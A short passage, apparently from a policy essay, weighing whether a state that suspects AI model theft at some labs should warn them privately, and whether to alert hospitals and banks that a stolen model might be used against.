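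If the state in the example had instead warned the ten labs privately, seven would have had a chance to repair something and three would have spent a few hours looking for a fault that didn't exist. Private warnings can fail as well, since a lab may ignore them and its government may resent them. The state would then have to consider whom else to tell. Hospitals and banks that a stolen model might be used against can act on a 30% chance without proof about the lab, and they don't need to know its name.
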